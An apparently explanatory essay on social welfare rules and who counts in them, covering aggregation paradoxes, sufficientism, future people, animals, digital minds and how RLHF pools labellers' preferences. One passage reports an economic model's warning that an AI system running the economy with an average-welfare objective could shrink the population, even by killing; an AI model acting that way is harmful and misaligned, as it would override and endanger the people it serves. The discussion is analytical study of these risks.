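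Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that judgements like Scanlon's can lead to maximin. They start by rejecting the tyranny of aggregation, in which tiny gains to many well-off people justify a much larger loss to the worst off. They add replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same if every person in both is copied the same number of times. Combined with standard conditions such as Pigou-Dalton, these two requirements lead to the tyranny of non-aggregation, in which the worst off get full priority even when a tiny gain to them imposes substantial losses on any number of others.

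Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009), in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the conflict with two judgements:

- Priority: raising one of the worst off from 0 to 3 is worth taking one unit from each of the best off, however many there are, as long as they stay above 80.
- Aggregation: in a population of at least five, a loss of less than 5 units to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains at least 50.

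Suppose 100 people are at 0 and 400 are at 200. The priority judgement supports raising one poor person to 3 and lowering each of the 400 rich people by 1. It supports repeating this for each of the other poor people. After a hundred steps, the poor are at 3 and the rich are at 100. Since every step was an improvement, the starting point cannot be better than the end.

With just five people, the aggregation judgement implies that (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), because one person loses 3 and the other four gain 100 each. Copying each list a hundred times gives the starting point and the end of the sequence, respectively. By replication invariance, the starting point must be better than the end, which is a contradiction.

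Under replication invariance, only people's shares of the population matter, which conflicts with the priority judgement because that judgement protects a single person however small a share of the population they are. The conflict remains even if the judgement is restricted to cases where the worst off are very poor and the best off are very rich.

Repetition makes either tyranny worse. Each rich person in the example gives up only one unit at a time, but loses half their well-being over the sequence. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, points out that repeated aggregation can also impose a severe sacrifice on one person through many small losses. He suggests applying aggregation only within a limited range of well-being levels. Without a limit like this, a planner who keeps optimizing could ruin an omitted person through steps that each look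 acceptable.

Sakamoto also asks how many people must gain before one person's small loss is acceptable. If the answer is a fixed number, such as a million, aggregation conflicts with priority for the worst off even without replication invariance. If it is a fixed proportion, such as 90 percent of the population, the two are compatible, but only without replication invariance. He cites several experiments that support balancing the interests of majorities and minorities, so probably few people would be happy with either extreme.

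Another way out is to give up consistency. On a view that Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute to Nagel and Scanlon, we should compare outcomes two at a time and choose the one in which the largest individual complaint is smaller. A person's complaint against an outcome is how much worse they do in it than in the other, with extra weight for the worse off. If complaints are differences in the square root of well-being, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). A planner who followed this rule could move from leaving two people with nothing to leaving one, then none, then two again.

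### Between the sum and maximin

Other rules give the worst off more protection than the utilitarian sum does, without letting them decide everything. Rank-weighted sums, also called generalized-Gini rules, give the most weight to the worst-off person. Sufficientist rules prioritize bringing people up to a threshold. Lexicographic utilitarianism adds up how well people's basic needs are met and uses other goods only to break ties.

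Suppose a hundred people each have a welfare level of 50, and an objective omits some of them, who fall to 5. The table shows how many units each of the others would have to gain to make up for this.

| Rule | One person omitted | Ten people omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.45 | 5 |
| Rank-weighted sum, mild weights | 0.91 | 10.6 |
| Rank-weighted sum, weights that double at each step down | 45 | about 46,000 |
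| Sufficientist, threshold at 55 | 0.69 | no gain is enough |
| Sufficientist, threshold at 40 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |
| Lexicographic utilitarian, first 40 units are basic needs | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |
| Maximin and leximin | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

#### Rank-weighted sums

Lara Buchak defends a rank-weighted rule. She thinks the good of the relatively worse off counts for more in determining how well a group is doing, but she does not think inequality is bad in itself. In one version of the rule, the best-off share p of the population has a combined weight of p², which leaves the worst-off share s with 1 − (1−s)². This formula gives the mild weights in the table.

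With these weights, the worst-off person in a hundred has a weight of 0.0199 instead of 0.01, and the worst-off ten together have 0.19 instead of 0.10. The welfare loss from omitting a small group is therefore nearly twice as large as under the utilitarian sum, but it still shrinks towards zero as the group does, and a large enough gain to the others can always outweigh it. This version satisfies replication invariance, so it is still subject to the tyranny of aggregation.

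Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a much steeper version, the geometric Gini, in which each person has twice the weight of the next person up, so the worst-off person has slightly more weight than everyone else combined. If one person is at 5 and the others are at 95, the outcome is about as good as everyone being at 50, whether there are ten people or a billion. If the ten worst-off people are left out, the rest have only about a thousandth of the weight, which is why the required gain is so large.

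The geometric Gini satisfies both the priority and the aggregation conditions, but violates replication invariance. Under this rule, losing a tenth of the people is far worse in a population of a hundred than in a population of ten, because it means losing ten people instead of one. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that a given degree of inequality might be more alarming in a larger population, since more people suffer from it, but they find replication invariance too compelling to give up. Sakamoto objects that rules of this kind protect minorities too much at the expense of everyone else. Such rules also violate separability, so one omitted person's weight falls from about a half to about a quarter if somebody else is even worse off.

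#### Sufficiency thresholds

The version of sufficientism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each outcome two scores. For the first, the planner counts each person's well-being only up to the threshold, applies a concave function (the square root in the table) and adds up the results. The second score is the total well-being above the threshold, and it is used only to break ties in the first.

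With the threshold at 40, everyone starts with enough. An omitted person who falls to 5 lowers the first score, and the others cannot raise it because they are already above 40. The plan therefore fails even if it omits only one person in a billion. With the threshold at 55, the others start below it, and their small gains can add up to more than one person's loss. If the plan omits ten people out of a hundred, the other ninety reach 55 before their gains make up for the loss, and gains above 55 don't count. Sufficientism therefore protects small groups best when nearly everyone else has enough, and much less in a poor society.

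With a threshold of 40, an omitted person's fall from 60 to 40 counts exactly as it would under the utilitarian sum, but no gain above the threshold can compensate for a further fall to 39.99. If the threshold is 400 grams of rice, the objection to maximin applies again to anyone living on exactly that amount, at least when everyone else has enough. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider a related way out of their dilemma, in which large gains can outweigh one person's small loss only if the people who gain remain below a fixed level.

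Rusonik and colleagues mention a simpler form of sufficientism that only counts how many people have enough. This can be worse for an omitted group than the utilitarian sum, because the count doesn't change when someone already below the threshold falls from 39 to 5. They suggest adding a secondary criterion that measures how far people's needs are met. This would register the fall, but only as a tie-breaker.

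#### Needs before wants

Rusonik and colleagues propose a rule they call lexitarian, which uses several utility functions ranked by importance. The first might measure health and nutrition, and the second self-fulfilment. The planner compares totals on the first function and uses the second only to break ties. The planner could then justify giving some people less food to provide medicine for the sick, but not to provide art classes.

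The rule follows from four axioms, one of which is that adding the same people to both options never changes which is better. The axioms do not determine which goods come first. That depends on which conditions of life the planner treats as comparable. Two conditions are comparable if enough people in either one would be at least as good as a single person in the other.

In the table, the first 40 units of well-being represent basic needs, which everyone else has already met. The omitted person loses 35 of those units, and no gain to the others beyond their basic needs can compensate for that. But if the others' basic needs were also unmet, a gain of one unit to each of 36 people would outweigh the loss. The rule is utilitarian when it compares basic needs, so the share bound applies there too, under the same premises.

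This solves the problem of the 390 grams, because taking 10 grams from the poorest person is acceptable if it feeds enough other people. But taking all 400 grams may be acceptable too. The planner could reduce this risk by using a concave function for nutrition, which the axioms allow. Even then, enough small gains in other people's nutrition would outweigh one person's starvation.

The order of needs can also exclude people. Suppose the planner classes wheelchair ramps as a convenience and not a basic need. Any plan that slightly improves nutrition will then beat one that lets wheelchair users leave their homes, however many of them there are. The planner counts them, but what they most need affects the choice only if the plans tie on everything ranked higher. Rusonik and colleagues want planners to judge needs instead of adding up people's own preferences, partly because preferences are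 hard to observe and people have reasons to exaggerate them. They suggest that confining planners to needs would help limit the planners' power, but deciding what counts as a need gives planners considerable power over anyone whose needs are unusual.

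## Who belongs in the count: animals, future people and people who die

The planning office that left out the tenth district violated Strong Pareto and Anonymity only because the list of people covered all ten districts. If the list had covered only the other nine, the office's average would have satisfied both axioms. The results about omitted people, from the floor theorem to the share bound, also start from a list of those who count. None of the five rules determines who belongs on that list. They take the welfare levels w₁ to w_N as given, and would work just as well on a list of landowners or on one that included every mouse.

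Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions facing anyone who designs an AI system to follow society's combined ethical views: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He points out that research in machine ethics has concentrated on measurement, and research in social choice theory on aggregation.

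Baum illustrates standing with a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. People outside the car have no standing, although its driving affects them. The passengers may prefer speed, while everyone else would prefer less pollution. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed.

Standing in Baum's sense concerns whose ethical views count, which is a separate question from whose well-being counts. A baby has no views about traffic policy but can still be harmed by exhaust fumes. A planner who counted only the well-being of people old enough to vote would leave out at least the under-15s, who are about a quarter of humanity.

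Designers cannot leave the AI system to decide who counts, because a vote on who may vote needs an initial electorate. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum argues that designers who choose an ethical theory in advance must likewise decide whether it covers future generations or the AI itself.

### People who die

Suppose 90 people in a town have a welfare level of 60 and the other ten have a level of 20, where the level describes how well each year of a person's life goes. The town closes a clinic that only those ten use, and they die at age 40 instead of 80. No one else is affected.

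An official who surveys only the living will now find 90 people at 60. To count whole lives, the official could multiply each person's yearly level by the fraction of 80 years that they live, which gives the ten a lifetime level of 10 instead of 20.

| Measure | Clinic stays open | Clinic closes, only the living count | Clinic closes, whole lives count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 56 | 60 | 55 |
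| Total | 5,600 | 5,400 | 5,500 |
| Equivalent under the square root | 55.0 | 60 | 53.1 |
| Maximin | 20 | 60 | 10 |

If only the living count, the death of anyone below the average raises the average. The effect is largest under maximin, which gives the ten people at 20 complete priority while they are alive. Their deaths raise the minimum from 20 to 60, which is more than the town could have achieved by raising all ten to 59. The total falls, but births can restore it, since four new people at 60 add more than the ten deaths removed.

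The same thing happens when people leave a service. In the earlier example, where a minority gradually leaves because of frequent errors, the average error drops from 13 percent to 11.4 percent in two rounds, although nobody gets better answers.

Prioritarians usually avoid this problem by applying their function to lifetime well-being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But if whole lives count, the list may have to include people who died long ago. Separable rules can ignore them because nothing we do now changes their well-being, but rules that use an average cannot. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, recounts Parfit's objection that if the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone will be again, having children would lower the average and so make things worse, however good the children's lives were. Maximin again faces the problem of the incurable patient, because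 it ranks all our options as equal if somebody in history had a worse life than anyone will have from now on.

Dropping the dead from the count can also reward violence. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) imagines two countries. One builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans. The other invests in weapons and kills everyone in the first country, and the system then follows the killers' values. Under a rule that gives standing to all living adults, these deaths don't count as a loss, because the victims no longer have standing. Baum argues that designers therefore need a separate ethical standard for judging such acts.

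He also gives the historical example of the genocide of Indigenous peoples in the Americas, who would otherwise make up a much larger share of the population there. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so an AI system that polled only people alive today would give those values less weight because of the genocide. Counting whole lives would not fully correct this, because the missing people include descendants who were never born.

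### Future people

How many people will exist depends partly on what planners do, so a rule for a fixed list has to be extended. The two simplest extensions are to maximize the total or the average. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare them as objectives for an AI system that has taken over the economy. ("p(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) They call the total the Benthamite objective and the average the Millian one. With equal consumption c(t) for everyone, the two can be written as

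Benthamite: ∫ N(t) × e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) × M(t) dt

Millian: ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) × M(t) dt

Here N(t) is the population at time t, u is the utility a person gets from consumption, ρ is the discount rate, and M(t) is the probability that humanity survives until t. The only difference is the factor N(t).

A small example shows how much this factor can matter. Suppose N people share 10,000 units of resources equally. A person with r units has a welfare level of √r − 1, so a life with one unit is neither good nor bad.

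| Objective | Best number of people | Level of each |
|---|---|---|
| Average, or maximin | 1 | 99 |
| Total | 2,500 | 1 |
| Sum of the square roots of levels | 5,625 | 0.33 |
| Total, counting only well-being above 3 and subtracting any shortfall | about 156 | 7 |

A planner maximizing the total prefers 2,500 people with lives barely above neutral to 100 people at a level of 9. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. The result is worse with a prioritarian planner using the square root, who chooses a larger population even though its total well-being is smaller, 1,875 against 2,500. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the Super-repugnant Conclusion. It happens because prioritarians give extra weight to units of well-being at low levels, and in the larger population every unit is at a low level.

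Maximizing the average has the opposite fault. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI system with the Millian objective would have reason to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to "outright killing". The warning applies if the average covers only people who are alive. If it covers everyone who ever lives, killing people early lowers their lifetime welfare, although preventing births can still raise the average. The warning also assumes that u depends on consumption per person. In parts of their model, u depends on humanity's total consumption, which gives the AI no reason to prefer fewer people.

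These extremes require a planner who can control population size, as Growiec and Prettner assume a powerful AI could. A city office has far less control over births and deaths, so it can often use an average without much harm, as long as it checks who has died or moved away.

The last row of the table uses a critical level, which is one way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The score sums each person's well-being minus the critical level, so a life below that level lowers the score. With the critical level at 3, creating someone at 2 makes the outcome worse, even though that person's life is good for them. The prioritarian version instead subtracts g(3) from each person's transformed well-being.

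Another approach is to count only people who will exist whatever we do. In Hong's version of a case from Parfit, conserving natural resources would give both the present population and a future population a welfare level of 100. Exploiting them would raise the present population to 110, but a different future population would exist, at 50. Neither future population exists in both outcomes, so a planner who counts only people who do will exploit the resources. Few people accept this result. The future people at 50 cannot complain that conservation would have been better for them, since they would not have existed under it, but it is hard to believe that the planner had no reason to bring about the happier future.

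Omitting future people could reduce welfare more than any other exclusion. The share bound gives no reassurance if most of the people who will ever live have not been born. Baum notes that Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years. Nobody can survey future people, so planners have to rely on someone to speak for them, and the weight future people get will depend on how much that person discounts the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted the future at rates from −6 percent to infinity. At 5 percent a year, a unit of well-being a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of a unit today.

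### Animals

If animals count, giving priority to the worse off may mean giving nearly everything to animals. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne discussed egalitarianism and animals in *Of Mice and Men* (2005), and Nils Holtug discussed prioritarianism and animals in a 2007 chapter. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites both but leaves the question for future research.

Suppose 1,000 people are at 50 and 9,000 hens are at 2 on a common scale, and well-being can be transferred between them without loss. Any prioritarian function then favours transfers until everyone is at 6.8. At γ = 2, a small gain to a hen at 2 counts 625 times as much as the same gain to a person at 50, so the planner should accept even a transfer that wastes 99.8 percent of what the person gives up. Like other results from the Atkinson family, this ratio depends on where the scale's zero point is set.

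One reply is that hens cannot use most of what people would give up. A library or a pension does nothing for a hen, and there is a limit to how good a hen's life can be. If no hen can rise above 5, the planner raises all of them to 5 and leaves people at 23. People keep more than they would without that limit, but they still lose over half their well-being. The reply is stronger if the easy ways of helping hens run out quickly. Larger cages and less painful slaughter might bring most of the possible gain while taking little from people, and many would welcome that result.

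A planner could also give each hen a lower weight because of its moral status. At γ = 2, a weight of 1/625 would make a small gain to a hen at 2 count the same as an equal gain to a person at 50. But choosing the weight to produce that answer does not justify it, and the weight would have to change whenever the levels did, because if the hens fell to 1, they would have priority again.

A more principled reply is to measure each being's welfare level relative to its capacities. If the best possible life is 100 for a person and 5 for a hen, people at 50 are at 50 percent of their maximum and hens at 2 are at 40 percent. The hens are still worse off by this measure, but not by much.

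| Rule | People | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting levels | 50 | 2 |
| Any prioritarian function, actual levels, hens limited to 5 | 23 | 5 |
| γ = 2, relative levels | 23 | 5 |
| γ = 5, relative levels | 37.4 | 3.4 |
| Maximin, relative levels | 46.9 | 2.3 |

Under maximin, using relative levels nearly removes the problem, but at γ = 2 it does not change the outcome here. Measuring a hen's welfare relative to its capacity makes the hen look better off, which lowers its priority. It also makes each unit of the hen's welfare count for more, since one unit is a fifth of a hen's capacity but a hundredth of a person's. These effects cancel at γ = 1. Below that, including under the utilitarian sum, relative levels favour the hens even more than actual levels do.

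Relative levels also have a troubling consequence for people. Someone born with a severe cognitive disability might be capable of reaching a welfare level of only 10. At 5, this person would count as no worse off than someone at 50 with ordinary capacities, and so have no special claim to help. Using the capacity typical of the species would avoid this, but would require explaining why a being's claims depend on what other members of its species can do.

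Leaving animals out is simpler, but the floor theorem then applies to them. Baum points out that robots already manage livestock on some farms. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue the present abuse of farm animals, or make it worse if they replace farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. If they also learn from the animals, they may find better ways of treating them, but might supply less meat or even conclude that the livestock should go free. Measuring animals' values is hard because animals cannot report them and people can only guess what their behaviour means.

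### Beings who gain more from everything

Beings with a very high capacity for well-being raise the opposite problem. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, which turns resources into well-being so efficiently that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds might be such beings, which they call super-beneficiaries, for example because they could run cheaply and live through many subjective years in a short time.

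Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten of these beings, each with 100 times the human's well-being. If the human's level is 1, replacing that person with the ten raises the total contribution from 1 to 1,000 and the sum of square roots from 1 to 100. It also raises the average. Each further replacement improves the outcome, so a world without humans comes out best. Capping each being's well-being at the human maximum doesn't change this conclusion, because there are still ten beings in place of one. Hong finds the same result for nearly all theories that judge outcomes by well-being alone.

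The argument is about which beings come to exist, so it does not by itself justify taking food from people already alive. A prioritarian with γ above 1 might refuse to starve existing people, because gains to others cannot always make up for such a loss, but still prefer that the next generation be digital.

Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, applies the concave function to the total well-being of each group:

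W = g(total for humans) + g(total for super-beneficiaries)

Suppose the super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources. If g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent of all resources. If g is the logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. Extending the calculation to γ = 2 gives humans about 97 percent. The theory therefore protects humanity from complete replacement, but humanity's share depends almost entirely on which g is chosen, and the theory doesn't settle that.

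Group prioritarianism can also give small groups much more weight than ordinary prioritarianism, which protects them least. If everyone is at the same level and one person in a thousand belongs to a separate group, taking the square root of each group's total welfare makes a unit for that group count about 32 times as much as a unit for the rest. But a group's total can be low because it has few members, even if they are all rich. Suppose ten royals have 1,000 each and a million poor people have 0.1 each. The royals' total is smaller, so a unit given to them counts about three times as much as a unit given to the poor. Hong discusses a similar case and suggests either measuring a group's welfare in a way that depends less on its size or accepting the result.

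The theory's results also depend on how people are grouped. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a group, and utilitarianism if everyone is in one group. Hong proposes grouping people by features that help to explain large differences in well-being, but leaves a full theory to others.

Dividing people into groups can appear to create value. A single group with a total of 1,000 scores 31.6 under the square root. If someone oppresses bald people just enough to make them a separate group, leaving totals of 500 and 499, the combined score rises to 44.7. Hong avoids this result by holding that outcomes with different groups cannot be compared. Oppressing bald people then makes the outcome neither better nor worse, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant to protect groups. The view still implies that, once super-beneficiaries exist alongside humans, wiping out the humans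 would be worse than sharing with them.

### Those who can bargain and those who can be harmed

An AI system's objective could include only those whose cooperation its builders need, or everyone the system could harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and some of his critics disagree about whom to include in coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Yudkowsky would include all humans, and these critics would add animals and other sentient beings.

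The case for counting only humans starts from bargaining. A small group building a powerful system has reason to fear opposition from everyone it leaves out, and those people can join forces and demand to be included. They will probably insist on including all humans, even a remote tribe that has never heard of AI, because if a coalition can exclude the tribe, its weaker members have to worry that they will be next. "All humans" is also a clear line, and including a few more people leaves the others with only slightly less.

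Animals cannot join such a coalition, and "all sentient beings" is a much vaguer criterion that might also include beings whose values are hostile to ours. Baum also warns that AI systems with standing could be copied until they outvoted everyone else, although he compares denying them standing for that reason to apartheid. Defenders of a human-only list add that it need not neglect animals, because the system will act on any concern for animals that people have or would have after reflection. If people would have no such concern, defenders see little reason for them to build a system that overrides their own values.

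Critics reply that bargaining power does not explain why we should include babies, people with severe cognitive disabilities or people who know nothing about AI, since these groups can put little pressure on the builders. Others may defend them for fear of being excluded next, but that fear protects them only while the coalition needs its weaker members. If bargaining power were the only reason to include people, a laboratory that was certain it could exclude everyone else without consequences for itself would have no reason to include them. Most people would think it wrong to exclude them, which suggests that vulnerability to harm matters apart from the power to resist it.

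Human concern is also an unreliable substitute for including animals directly. Animals would count only as much as people happen to care about them, and people who oppose cruelty may still want cheap meat. Reflection might change their minds, but there is no guarantee. Critics regard even a small chance that people would remain indifferent as too great a risk for a being that could suffer on an enormous scale.

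The two sides disagree partly about what can give someone a reason to act. Defenders of the human-only list ask why anyone should act against all of their own values, including those they would have after reflection. Their critics think suffering can give people a reason to prevent it whether or not they care about it.

Baum's distinction between views and well-being allows a practical compromise. Designers could let only humans decide what the system does, but require it to count harm to animals and digital minds. Hostile beings could not then take control by outvoting people. Such beings could still claim most of the resources if they gained enough well-being from them, so the compromise would also need a limit on utility monsters.

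## Whose preferences enter AI training, and what pooling does to them

When a developer trains an AI model on human feedback, the people whose well-being counts are those whose answers the developer collects, so the developer never has to write a list of who counts. How much each person counts depends on how the training procedure combines the answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

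1. Labellers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer in each pair.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the answers labellers tended to pick score higher.
3. The developer trains the AI model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the chance that a labeller picks x is

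1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

A score lead of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 to 95 percent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that this formula describes one person with stable tastes whose choices are somewhat random. When the comparisons come from many people with different tastes, the fitted scores describe a "mythical" user who may not resemble any real person.

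Developers never ask most of the people who will use the model about their preferences. Labellers with unusual tastes can lose every vote in the pooled comparisons. People affected by someone else's use of the model may have no part in any of the three steps.

### Who gets asked

Developers collect preference comparisons from a few thousand people to train models that serve billions, as Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. The labellers are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated.

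Some recent datasets draw on a wider range of people. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, contains more than 200,000 comparisons by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to study how training treats individuals. To estimate each person's preferences, they keep only the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses, which excludes at least a fifth of the dataset's annotators.

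Most studies of whose opinions models reflect are older. Gârbacea cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, in which models' opinions correlated up to 0.3 points more strongly with liberal, educated, Western groups than with other groups. A 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues found lower agreement with people in the Global South than in Western countries. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the results are better evidence of how the problem arose than of how large it is now.

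Being left out of the pool harms people only where their preferences differ from those of the people in it. On those questions, a group with few labellers has too little weight, like the district that returned few survey forms. Speakers of every language want correct arithmetic, so a group with few labellers loses nothing on arithmetic questions.

### People affected by someone else's assistant

If a landlord asks an AI assistant for a letter refusing to return a tenant's deposit, a labeller comparing two drafts will probably judge how well each serves the landlord. Even if the developer asked every user which draft they preferred and weighted their answers equally, the tenant's loss would count only to the extent that users cared about tenants.

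Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he doesn't mind and changes nothing, direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed.

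Korinek and Balwit accept that a socially aligned system may harm some people. A system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some workers, as long as the benefits and harms are weighed the way society would choose. Ideally, this would be done with a social welfare function, such as the utilitarian sum or maximin. But because people disagree about many outcomes, in practice Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system not contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees.

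That protects an omitted group only weakly. The rest of society often disagrees about whether the group deserves more, and the agreed rankings then don't settle what the system should do. Korinek and Balwit also observe that larger groups agree on less, so the people of one town may give a system more guidance than all of humanity can. Rights are their main example of protections that can still win wide agreement.

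Developers can take some account of outsiders in the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a dataset in which some labellers compared answers for helpfulness and others compared them for harmlessness, preferring answers that did not comply with harmful requests. The people at risk still depend on a labeller to imagine the harm.

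### Direction without intensity

Even if the developer asks every user and nobody else is affected, pooled training does not maximize the utilitarian sum, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect of pooling preferences with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the grant to afford college.

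Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. They show that if users instead reported the value of each answer as a number, an ordinary least-squares regression would recover average utility even with the context hidden. The numbers would have to mean the same thing for different people, and Harsanyi's theorem also needs this common scale.

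Comparisons do carry some information about intensity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who barely prefers an answer will often pick the other one, while someone who cares a lot almost never will. The trouble is the shape of the curve:

| How much better x is for the labeller | Chance of picking x |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

If a person's chance of voting for x rose in a straight line with how much they benefit from it, the share of votes for x would give the average benefit exactly, as Gölz and colleagues explain, even if nobody recorded who cast which vote. The actual curve is nearly straight for small differences in benefit, so pooled training comes close to the utilitarian sum when nobody has much at stake. It departs from that sum when a few people have far more at stake than the rest.

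Aouad and colleagues, whose 70/30 example had a mild majority outvoting a minority with far more at stake, also derive the weight that pooled training gives each user. When differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted preferences are a weighted average of everybody's, and each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so their choices have lower variance and they get lower weights, which almost completely offsets the extra strength of their preferences. Under this formula, someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's may have only 1.9 times the influence, and hardly more if they are a hundred times as strong.

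Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits scores that predict the majority's choice in as many comparisons as possible, without matching the size of the majority. It recovers the utilitarian ranking if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with "digital twins" of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But preferences aren't spread this way in the cases that matter most for exclusion, and in the 70/30 example the sign estimator also follows the majority.

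### A hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible answers, a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks them by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

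Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a medicine with no warning, a short warning or a long one. Sixty percent of users want as little warning as possible. The other 40 percent like the short warning best and no warning least. The table shows how many users prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against none | Against short | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
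| Short warning | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Long warning | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model scores the short warning highest, although a majority would prefer no warning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which doesn't always select an option that beats every other one head to head.

Here the rule helps the minority, and it might well raise total welfare, since the 40 percent may have much more at stake. But it helps them only because the chatbot produced a long warning as one of the options. Otherwise, labellers would have compared only the other two answers, and the one with no warning would have won by 60 to 40. A minority's influence can therefore depend on which answers the model happened to generate, which has nothing to do with how much anyone cares.

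A group of labellers that understands the pooling rule can also gain by misreporting its preferences, at the expense of a group that answers honestly. If the 60 percent claim to prefer the long warning to the short one, the short warning's average drops to 40 percent and having no warning wins.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the worst-case performance of a training method by its distortion. This is the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 5 means that users could get as little as a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

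Utilities in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. A user chooses x over y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). At β = 10, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons.

Suppose β is 10 and there are two answers, A and B. A tenth of users value B at 1 and A at 0. The others value A at 0.023 and B at 0. A wins 50.2 percent of comparisons, so pooled training favours it, even though B's average utility of 0.1 is about 4.8 times A's average of about 0.021.

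A better way of calculating from the votes cannot fix this, because a population in which everyone very slightly prefers A would also give it 50.2 percent of the votes. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can distinguish the two populations. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. Collecting more comparisons from each user does not lower this bound for RLHF.

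RLHF can do worse than the minimum. It has been compared with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote.

| Method | Free choice of answers | Model must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

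The right-hand column is closer to practice, since the third step of RLHF keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. With that constraint, the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. The distortion has no limit if the way developers pick one answer in a pair depends on the other. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

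These are worst cases, and results in real populations may be much better. The ratio also depends on the zero point, as the share bound does. If every utility in the example were 0.5 higher, people would make the same choices and lose the same amount if A were chosen, but B would be only 15 percent better. Whatever the zero point, pooled comparisons can favour the answer with the lower average utility.

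### Training a reward model for each group

One alternative to pooling everyone's preferences is to train separate reward models for groups of people with similar tastes. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a single model for everyone in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80 or 85 percent of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons in total on 20 prompts.

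The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the answers they had preferred, without using the true groups, and fitted a simple reward model to each cluster. They tested the models on raters who were not in the training data.

| Accuracy | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
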